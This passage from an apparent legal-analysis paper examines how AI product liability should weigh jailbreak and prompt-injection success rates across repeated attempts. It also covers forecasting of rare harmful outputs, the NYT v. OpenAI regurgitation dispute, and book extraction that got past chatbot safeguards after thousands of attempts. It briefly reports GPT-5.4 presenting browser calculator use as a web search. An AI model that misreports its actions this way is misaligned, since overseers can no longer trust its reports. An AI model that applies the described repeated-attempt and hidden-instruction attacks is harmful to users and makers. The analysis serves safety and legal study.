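VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers, the latest dating from May 2026, and found that only Anthropic showed how success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, while Google and Meta did not break down results by number of attempts. OpenAI's more recent figures for GPT-6 Sol are also single scores, with 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

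A single score doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If every hidden instruction has an independent 2.87% chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If 2.87% of the instructions always work and the rest never do, trying each instruction 100 times leaves the success rate at 2.87%. The published score is consistent with both cases, so a court would have to ask OpenAI for the underlying results to tell which is true.

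### Two ways to measure a safeguard

Anthropic's September card also reports tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded. The two successes occurred in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios (14%).

Whether a safeguard seems worth having can depend on whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario. In a harder test involving computer code, 91% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. When Anthropic turned on probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, the rate fell to 18%. But with or without the probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

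A plaintiff who proposed the probes as a safer design would point out that they stopped four-fifths of the successful attacks. A maker that had left them out would answer that a determined attacker would have got through anyway. The plaintiff has the better argument if the real attacker could try only once or twice, but the maker does if the attacker could try 200 times. A safeguard would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 1,900 to limit the chance of a break within 200 independent attempts to 10%.

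The results also depend on which parts of the product the tester includes. Some safety filters pass a request to an older model, and in the harder coding test every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model's replies. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report that no attack in that test succeeded on the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. A court should still judge the two models together, because a customer who buys the service gets both.

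### What a large N shows about the attacker

*Barker* established that a maker must design for foreseeable misuse, and the number of attempts, N, helps show which misuse is foreseeable. Curious teenagers and angry customers will try a forbidden request ten times. Few people will try 10,000 times by hand, so a success that takes that many attempts usually points to someone deliberately using a program to get the output.

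The attempts are also evidence of what the attacker knew, since anyone who has been refused 7,000 times can tell that the maker wanted to withhold the material. This evidence helps the maker much less if the person suing is someone other than the attacker, as with the user who kept asking for a dangerous dose.

A large N also raises the question of why the maker allowed so many attempts. Suppose a chatbot suspends an account after 20 attempts at the same forbidden request. The next table shows an attacker's chance of success.

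| Success rate per attempt | Within 20 attempts | Within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 63.2% |

The limit does little against a request that succeeds one time in ten, and preventing those successes requires a better model or filter. It works very well against requests that rarely succeed, which account for most of the rise in best-of-N success rates as attempts increase. A plaintiff could therefore propose the limit as a reasonable alternative design in the same cases where the maker stresses how many attempts the attacker needed.

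The maker would have several answers. An attacker with 500 accounts could still make 10,000 attempts, though opening that many accounts takes time and may cost money. The software must also recognise differently worded prompts as the same request, and it will sometimes suspend a novelist or a nurse who has a good reason to rephrase a question. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot count attempts, because attackers can run the model on their own computers.

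Monitoring may work better than a fixed limit. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Suppose the maker detects one attempt in 1,000 and closes the account immediately. An attacker whose success rate is one in 10,000 then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being caught, even with unlimited attempts.

Neither measure helps much if the attacker spreads the attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email with hidden instructions sent to a thousand inboxes. Each user's agent sees the message once, so a limit on attempts per user would never be reached. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The maker or the email provider would have to notice the same message arriving in many places.

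### Cheap attempts

Making many attempts takes an attacker little effort, because a program can make them automatically. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. If each attempt used 500 tokens in each direction, it would cost 2.4 cents, and 10,000 attempts would cost $240. Feng and colleagues therefore assume that real attackers can make thousands of attempts in parallel.

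The price of the tokens is a minimum estimate of what an attack requires, because the attacker also has to find the successful reply among thousands of refusals and useless answers. A program can do much of this sorting, as the automatic judges did in the experiments, but those judges sometimes disagreed. An attacker with no expertise also may not know whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

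Low prices make it harder for a maker to plead ignorance. At the same rates, 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 requests would cost about $38,000, a small sum for a company developing a leading model. Makers have also automated the search. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models so that it could fix weaknesses before wider release. A maker with such a tool would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack that took a few thousand attempts.

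However, finding a weakness is much easier than removing it, and in some states the plaintiff would still have to name a safer design. A large number of attempts is a weak excuse for a maker that let one account send 10,000 versions of the same request without noticing. The excuse is stronger if the maker limited and monitored attempts and the attacker had to work hard to avoid being caught.

A maker also can't infer from a long run of failed attacks that its system would withstand other kinds of attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. The rule of three would put the success rate below about one in 2,000, but only for attacks like those already tried. Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, and advised against using such systems where an injection could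 cause irreversible damage.

That advice suggests another alternative design, which reduces what a successful attack can do. If an assistant must get its user's approval before sending money or deleting files, an attacker who succeeds on attempt 6,001 still needs the user to approve the action.

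## Forecasting rare outputs: from one query to a whole deployment

Best-of-N tests start from requests that a model should refuse. Before releasing a chatbot, a company also needs to know what will happen when millions of people ask whatever they like, but it can test only a small fraction of those queries. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast failures that a small test would miss.

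Forecasts of rare outputs rely on the fact that a query can be risky even if its first reply is harmless. A question that produces a dangerous dose once in 50 replies will usually pass a test of one reply, but its elicitation probability, *p*, is still 0.02. If the highest values of *p* rise in a regular pattern as more queries are tested, a tester can extend the pattern to estimate the highest values among more queries than anyone could test.

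### Three measures of risk

Suppose users send *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. Worst-query risk is the highest of them:

max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold *τ* that the tester chooses:

(number of queries with *p*ᵢ > *τ*) / *n*

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once:

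1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If every query has the same *p*, this becomes the formula for repeated attempts at one prompt.

The measures can give different rankings of which of two models is more dangerous. Suppose a tester asks two models the same five questions about doses. Model A always answers four of them safely, but half the time it gives a dangerous answer to the fifth. Model B gives a dangerous answer to each question 20% of the time.

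| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 20% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 67.2% |
| Average number of dangerous answers | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A has the higher worst-query risk and Model B the higher aggregate risk, while behaviour frequency can favour either model, depending on the threshold. The last row is the sum of the five probabilities. It is not one of the three measures, but it is useful in large deployments because aggregate risk cannot exceed 100% and so hardly distinguishes a chatbot that will cause ten injuries from one that will cause 10,000.

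### From 1,000 test questions to 100,000

The forecast takes five steps.

1. Draw a small random set of the queries that users will send, and estimate *p* for each one.

2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A *p* of 0.0001 becomes −2.22 and a *p* of 0.5 becomes 0.37, so higher scores mean more risk.

3. Take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000, the top score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth is roughly a one-in-100 event.

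4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.

5. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* exceeds, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment. That score is *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability, *p* = *e*^(−*e*^(−*ψ*)).

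Suppose a tester tries 1,000 dose questions. The riskiest has a *p* of one in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest has a *p* of one in 100 million. For simplicity, assume the line passes through both points. On that line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the number of zeros in the riskiest question's odds.

| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
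| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

The tester might never see a dangerous reply, yet would forecast that one of the next 100,000 questions will produce such a reply 10% of the time. The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is one question in 100,000 at a threshold of 10%. To forecast aggregate risk, the tester simulates a deployment, taking most elicitation probabilities from the test and the highest ones from the line.

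The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. The highest values from many different distributions approach one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the tail follows such a line. Jones and colleagues had reasons to expect the Gumbel pattern, but the theory does not guarantee it for any particular model.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

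In their main experiment, which concerned misuse, they chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and had a model write 100,000 queries seeking information about each. They then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before their final training. In most of the tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate from the model's token probabilities.

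Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They do not say which of the three measures the 86% covers. For worst-query risk over the full range of set sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close.

They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Their method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The next table gives average errors in the misuse tests in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

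| Measure | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which would be too large for most lawsuits. But many of the true risks were so close to zero that a 50-fold error made little practical difference, and the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by less than two percentage points on average. A smaller experiment was closer to what a court would want. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. Their worst-query forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

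The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that users do not change their behaviour because of the model. Neither assumption is quite true of a public chatbot. A test set collected in spring contains no questions about a medicine approved in autumn, and patients who find that a new model can read photographs will start sending pictures of their pill bottles. The experiments also tested forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, while a popular chatbot may need a forecast for one a million times larger.

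### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain the forecast's errors in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Chance usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the top score in a set of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 event, but on average it is rarer than that, so the risk seems to climb faster than it does. If the true pattern is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low.

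A more serious error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of query. Suppose one dose question in 5,000 comes from someone converting teaspoons to millilitres, and the chatbot answers 30% of those dangerously. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including none of them, and a line fitted to the other questions would not reflect the problem. Fifty million questions would include about 10,000 of this kind, and about 3,000 would get dangerous replies.

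This difficulty seems to arise with real conversations too. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues saw underestimates much less often, perhaps because a model wrote all their queries about each substance from the same instructions, making them more alike than real users' questions.

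Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until forecasts about it become accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. When they left out a safeguard, though, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. So a maker that can accurately predict its product's failures has not necessarily made the product safer.

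### Estimating *p* with fewer samples

Measuring a *p* of one in 10,000 by counting takes tens of thousands of replies to a single question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, then weighted each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each one. The 50 replies then count as 0.05 of a reply, and dividing 0.05 by 500 gives a *p* of one in 10,000.

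The method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies to match estimates from ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues also showed how misleading a small test can be. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. It looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but worse after about 1,000 samples per request.

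Innocent-looking changes in wording mattered even more. One rewrite of a request for ways to spread xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The patient's *p* could therefore differ from the tester's by a factor of 100,000 or more. Angell and colleagues predicted the highest risk among some queries from estimates for others with good accuracy, but they split a set of rewrites at random, so versions of the same request probably fell on both sides and made the prediction easier.

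Two later methods measure the failure rate of a less safe version of a model and extrapolate to the safe one. Pernice and Aranguri blended the token scores of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a copy that no longer tended to refuse. They needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to identify the requests that the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead exaggerated the difference between a model before and after safety training. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Their method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled replies, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

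These methods use a model's internal activity or its full token probabilities, so the maker can use them but an injured patient usually cannot without a disclosure order. Some also tend to overestimate, while others tend to underestimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested estimators on very small models and found that the best choice depended on which error was more serious. When underestimates were penalized heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could outperform a more balanced one. An expert witness should therefore tell the court in which direction the chosen method tends to err, since each side has a reason to prefer one kind of error.

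### The dose question at different volumes

In the original dose example, everyone types the same words and *p* is always one in 10,000. Only the number of queries changes from row to row.

| Dose questions | Per-query risk | Chance of at least one dangerous reply | Average number of dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 5 |
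| 50 million | 0.01% | nearly 100% | 5,000 |

The chance of at least one dangerous reply reaches 99% after about 46,000 questions. A company that receives 50 million questions a year reaches that number in about eight hours, and one that receives 50,000 a year takes about eleven months. A lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that either company was almost certain to endanger somebody within a year, even though the busier one will do so a thousand times as often.

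This chatbot's aggregate risk is alarming, but the other two measures make it look safe. Its worst-query risk is 0.01%, and its behaviour frequency is zero at any threshold above that.

Now suppose that 10,000 of the 50 million questions contain a confusing phrase, that half the replies to those questions are dangerous, and that all other replies are safe. The average number of dangerous replies is still 5,000, but the worst-query risk is 50%. The maker would have a much easier job here, because it could find the phrase and fix the replies to questions that contain it. If the danger is spread evenly over every question, the maker has to check every reply.

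### Which measure should decide liability?

Per-query risk is the fairest way to compare two products, because it describes what a patient faces when she asks a question and doesn't depend on how many other people use the chatbot. It also allows a direct comparison with the packet or a pharmacist. But 0.01% sounds equally trivial whether it means five dangerous replies a year or 5,000, and a maker will prefer to quote the percentage.

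The number of failures matters more in American vehicle recall law. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a case about pickup-truck wheels, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government could begin to prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures. A federal trial court restated the rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). The number must be more than trivial but need not be "a substantial percentage of the total", and the manufacturer can then try to rebut the evidence. These cases were about whether a manufacturer had to act on a fault, not whether it owed damages. Totals suit that purpose because the benefit of a recall depends on how many people it protects.

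Judging whether a product is defective by its total number of harmful outputs penalises popular products. Suppose a rival chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 replies but receives 10,000 dose questions a year. It produces ten dangerous replies a year, against 5,000 from the popular chatbot. A court that compared totals would call the rival safer, although a patient who switched to it would run ten times the risk. A large company could also divide its users among subsidiaries, which would lower each one's total without making anyone safer.

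A product's popularity already affects how much its maker pays, because every injured patient can sue. Using popularity again to decide whether the product is defective would count it twice. But the total number of injuries matters when a precaution has a fixed cost, as the output filter did. The most sensible approach is to compare products by their risk per query and use the expected number of injuries to decide how much the maker should have spent on prevention.

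Worst-query risk is most useful to a patient who has saved her question, because if that wording produces a dangerous dose half the time, the maker cannot dismiss her answer as bad luck. But worst-query risk is a poor basis for judging the whole product, because the highest *p* tends to rise with the number of queries even if the model never changes. In the forecast above, it rose from one in 10,000 to one in ten just because more people asked. The riskiest question may also be one that nobody sends again.

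Behaviour frequency avoids that problem because it is a share of all queries, but either side could choose a threshold that suits its case. The measure would also miss a small risk spread over everyone, as it did when all the patients typed the same words.

### Does a forecast make a failure foreseeable?

Courts generally treat a harm as foreseeable if the maker could have foreseen that kind of harm, even if it could not have known who would suffer it or when. A maker that had forecast 5,000 dangerous doses a year could hardly argue that the next one was unforeseeable. Losing that defence would not settle the case, since Wyeth also knew that its vaccine would occasionally cause polio.

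Liability is harder to judge when a maker never made a forecast. Under comment j, ignorance is not always an excuse, and the method of Jones and colleagues has been public since February 2025. At least one leading company has since made forecasting part of its preparations for release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. The company then counts the bad replies and checks the forecast against real use after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

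Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also report failures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and it did so 21 times as often as forecast. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions closely enough. The company had foreseen the type of misbehaviour but badly underestimated its rate. A maker in that position could reasonably defend releasing the model, but the defence would weaken once monitoring revealed the true rate.

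OpenAI adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If one message in 100 to the dose chatbot is a dose question, an error in one dose answer in 10,000 appears on average once in a million messages, and a simulation of general traffic would probably miss it. A separate test of 30,000 dose questions would have a 95% chance of finding it. Whether the failure was foreseeable could therefore depend on whether a careful maker would have tested medical questions separately.

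How accurate a forecast must be depends on which precaution the patient says the maker should have taken. Ignoring wrongly blocked replies, the filter pays for itself at the company with 50 million questions a year if the error rate is above about 0.22 in 10,000. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 that is accurate to within a factor of three puts the rate between 0.33 and 3 in 10,000, and the filter is worth buying anywhere in that range. If the forecast is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true rate could be as low as 0.1 in 10,000, and the filter might be a waste of money. Even the rougher forecast would justify a warning beside dose answers.

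In Europe, foreseeability matters mainly through a defence. Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets a maker escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a maker that chose not to look can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence becomes harder to use as rare failures become easier to measure.

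A maker might still avoid forecasting for fear of creating evidence against itself. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing forecasts, and later checks on them, in system cards. That would give courts a record of what the maker expected before anyone was hurt, and a maker that had forecast carefully could use the record to answer claims made with hindsight. Outsiders can also make rough forecasts. When the researchers replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations instead of private ones, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A maker will struggle to argue that it could not have predicted a failure if a plaintiff's expert can predict it from public data.

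Most of these methods, however, measure only behaviour that someone has already defined. Jones and colleagues could forecast misuse involving 19 substances because they had listed them, but those forecasts would not have covered medicine doses. OpenAI's automated audit also searches replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, but it can find only what occurs in the sample. A court would therefore have to ask whether a reasonable maker would have listed dose errors. If the chatbot answers millions of questions about medicines, a reasonable maker almost certainly would have.

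## New York Times v. OpenAI: outputs found after thousands of attempts

A company can use its customers' conversations to forecast how often its chatbot will fail, but the people who sue it rarely see those conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over newspaper articles, and a federal court in New York made the company hand over about 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers are suing under copyright law, so they do not have to prove that ChatGPT is defective. The case still matters for defect law, because the two sides have argued since early 2024 about what an output proves if a tester had to try thousands of times to get it.

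The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to train language models. It also objected to "regurgitation", in which a model reproduces text from its training data. Its evidence included Exhibit J, more than 100 pages of outputs that it said infringed its copyright.

### Tens of thousands of attempts, or a few opening words?

In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results*, the company said the newspaper had exploited a bug, made tens of thousands of attempts and uploaded specific articles. It also said that "normal people" do not use its products this way. A month earlier, OpenAI had called word-for-word copying a "rare bug" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the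 full story’*).

The Times's lawyer Ian Crosby answered that the newspaper had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. In March the Times told the court that prompting with the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to produce the memorized text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

Both accounts could be true, because the wording of a prompt doesn't determine how many times it was tried. "Tens of thousands of attempts" could also describe two different tests. Suppose 50,000 attempts produce 100 copied articles. If the tester typed the opening words of 50,000 different articles once each, some of those 100 may be copied almost every time anybody types their opening words. If the tester instead tried 100 articles 500 times each and got one copy of each, a reader who typed the same words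 once would have roughly one chance in 500 of getting a copy.

The claim about uploaded articles raises a different problem. If the prompt already contains the article, the model can copy it from there, so the output is weak evidence of what the model learned in training. Similarly, a tester who asks a chatbot whether twelve tablets a day is safe learns whether it agrees with a wrong figure, not whether it would produce one on its own.

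Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it. OpenAI may already have known something about the attempts. In a July 2026 motion, the Times and its fellow publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) said OpenAI had searched its own records for the exhibit's examples soon after the lawsuit began. A company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes count a tester's failed attempts itself, whereas Suzuki had to rely on Consumers Union's records to count the runs in which its car stayed upright.

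Judge Sidney Stein has not decided whether a large number of attempts makes the examples less important. In April 2025 he refused to dismiss a claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. He relied on the publishers' examples and on "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his reference to the 100 pages of Exhibit J. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so examples the plaintiff picked can be enough.

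That ruling now matters less because the publishers dropped their theory of material contribution after the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider's liability for its customers' copying. Stein then refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

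### Why the court wanted 20 million conversations

According to OpenAI's (2025) objection to handing over ChatGPT conversations, the publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but not the text. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations connected with the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

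Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. She said OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting access to the evidence, would fail to protect its users. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

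OpenAI had compared its users to people whose telephones the government had tapped. Stein thought the users had a weaker privacy interest because they had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He noted that the company had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the orders he upheld had rejected the plan to produce only search results.

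OpenAI was right that nearly all the conversations had nothing to do with news, but they still count toward the total needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles. OpenAI could have supplied that total without the text of the conversations. The publishers had a better reason to want all the text, because whoever chooses the search terms influences how many copied passages are found. A search for "New York Times" would miss a copied article if neither the user nor ChatGPT mentioned the newspaper.

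The sampled conversations are evidence of how often users received copied text when using ChatGPT for their own purposes, which the Times could not measure with its own prompts, however many it sent. Exhibit J is evidence of what ChatGPT could produce when someone was looking for copied text.

### Twenty-four copies

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which it filed in September 2026, gives the results of four tests.

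| Who wrote the prompts | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 20 million conversations | 24 word-for-word copies |
| OpenAI's expert, about 710 random works | more than 68,000 outputs | none |
| OpenAI's expert, trying to force copying from 19 works | more than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the works' content on average |
| Publishers' experts, trying to force copying | more than 250 million prompts | partial copies of under 2.6% of the works |

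The 24 copies amount to 1.2 per million conversations. The publishers' experts ran different analyses and, by OpenAI's account, found between 0.02 and 1.1 per million. The longest passages anyone identified in users' conversations were 29 and 43 words long, far shorter than a typical news article.

Even a rate of 1.2 per million can produce many copied passages because ChatGPT has so many users. The publishers say that OpenAI has moved tens of billions of conversations into compressed storage. At the rate in the sample, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copied passages.

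OpenAI found no copying in a test of 68,000 outputs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, the result rules out only rates above about one in 23,000, with 95% confidence. If copying had occurred at the rate found in users' conversations, a test of that size would still have found no copying 92% of the time.

The publishers' test was large enough to find rare copying, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter it, because its prompts were meant to force copying and, according to OpenAI, the experts used models and settings unavailable in ordinary ChatGPT. The test is more useful for estimating how many articles the models have memorized. The Times's claims alone cover just over six million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* (2026), and 2.6% of six million is 156,000. OpenAI gave 2.6%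 as an upper limit for three groups of publishers together, so the Times's true total may be lower. For the articles the models reproduced in part, the experts recovered less than 4.4% of the text on average.

### Can anyone trust the sample?

The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They say OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, partly by continuing to delete records after a court ordered it to preserve them and partly through a processing error. They also say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, which is when it fetches current articles. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were complaining about routine practices and mischaracterizing events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions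 Motion* (2026).

Copying would probably still be rare even if the missing tenth of the sample were skewed. Suppose those two million conversations had contained copied passages ten times as often as the others. The true rate would then be about 2.3 per million instead of 1.2, a difference that might matter for damages.

The conversations that were unavailable for sampling are a bigger worry. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations, including ones that users had chosen to delete. Someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall may be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. If so, the rate among the surviving conversations would be too low, and nobody can now check by how much. OpenAI's redactions may have had a similar effect. According to the publishers, the first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, and a later version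 still hid some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which made copied text harder to find.

The publishers still want to use the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT works and uses their content. This distinction is fair, because even a biased sample can prove that something happened.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. These date from before the company began using a filter to block the copying of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

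### Where the case stands

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein on September 4, 2026 to rule without a trial. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted articles is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The publishers did not ask for a ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs, because they want a decision on sanctions first.

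The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof on market harm. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft must show that their copying does not harm the market for news, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI argues that there is no evidence of such harm.

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) supports fair use and argues that the court should judge outputs "under realistic conditions". If Stein agrees, the users' conversations should carry more weight than the 250 million prompts. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs supporting its side but left out any that supported the publishers. Stein had accepted 56 outside briefs by November 6 but had not yet taken up the fair use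 question on November 11, when Hendrix (2026) wrote *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

### One book and four chatbots

Researchers at Stanford and Yale have measured how much of a whole book a commercial model will reproduce. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four systems in August and September 2025. They reported these results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

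| System | Attempts needed to get past its safeguards | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The number of attempts is a poor guide to how much of the book a system will eventually reproduce. Claude resisted at first but then produced more of the text than the two systems that hadn't resisted. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A lawyer would have ranked Claude as safer than Gemini based only on the number of attempts, but as less safe based only on the share of the book recovered.

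The results from this one book are also not enough to conclude that GPT-4.1's safeguards were 20 times as strong as Claude's, because each count comes from a single run that stopped at the first success. If two systems' safeguards had the same chance of failing on each attempt, one system would still need at least 20 times as many attempts as the other in about one in ten pairs of runs.

The researchers warn against using their results to compare the systems' overall risk. They used different settings for each system, choosing those that recovered the most text among the settings they tried. They do not claim to have found the most text that any of the systems would reproduce. They also list the cost of the experiments as a limitation.

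*Harry Potter* was also atypical. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the text, though Claude reproduced almost all of two of them. The researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was already known to have memorized, so the results are weak evidence about the average book. By December 2025 Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot, but the method still worked on some of the systems.

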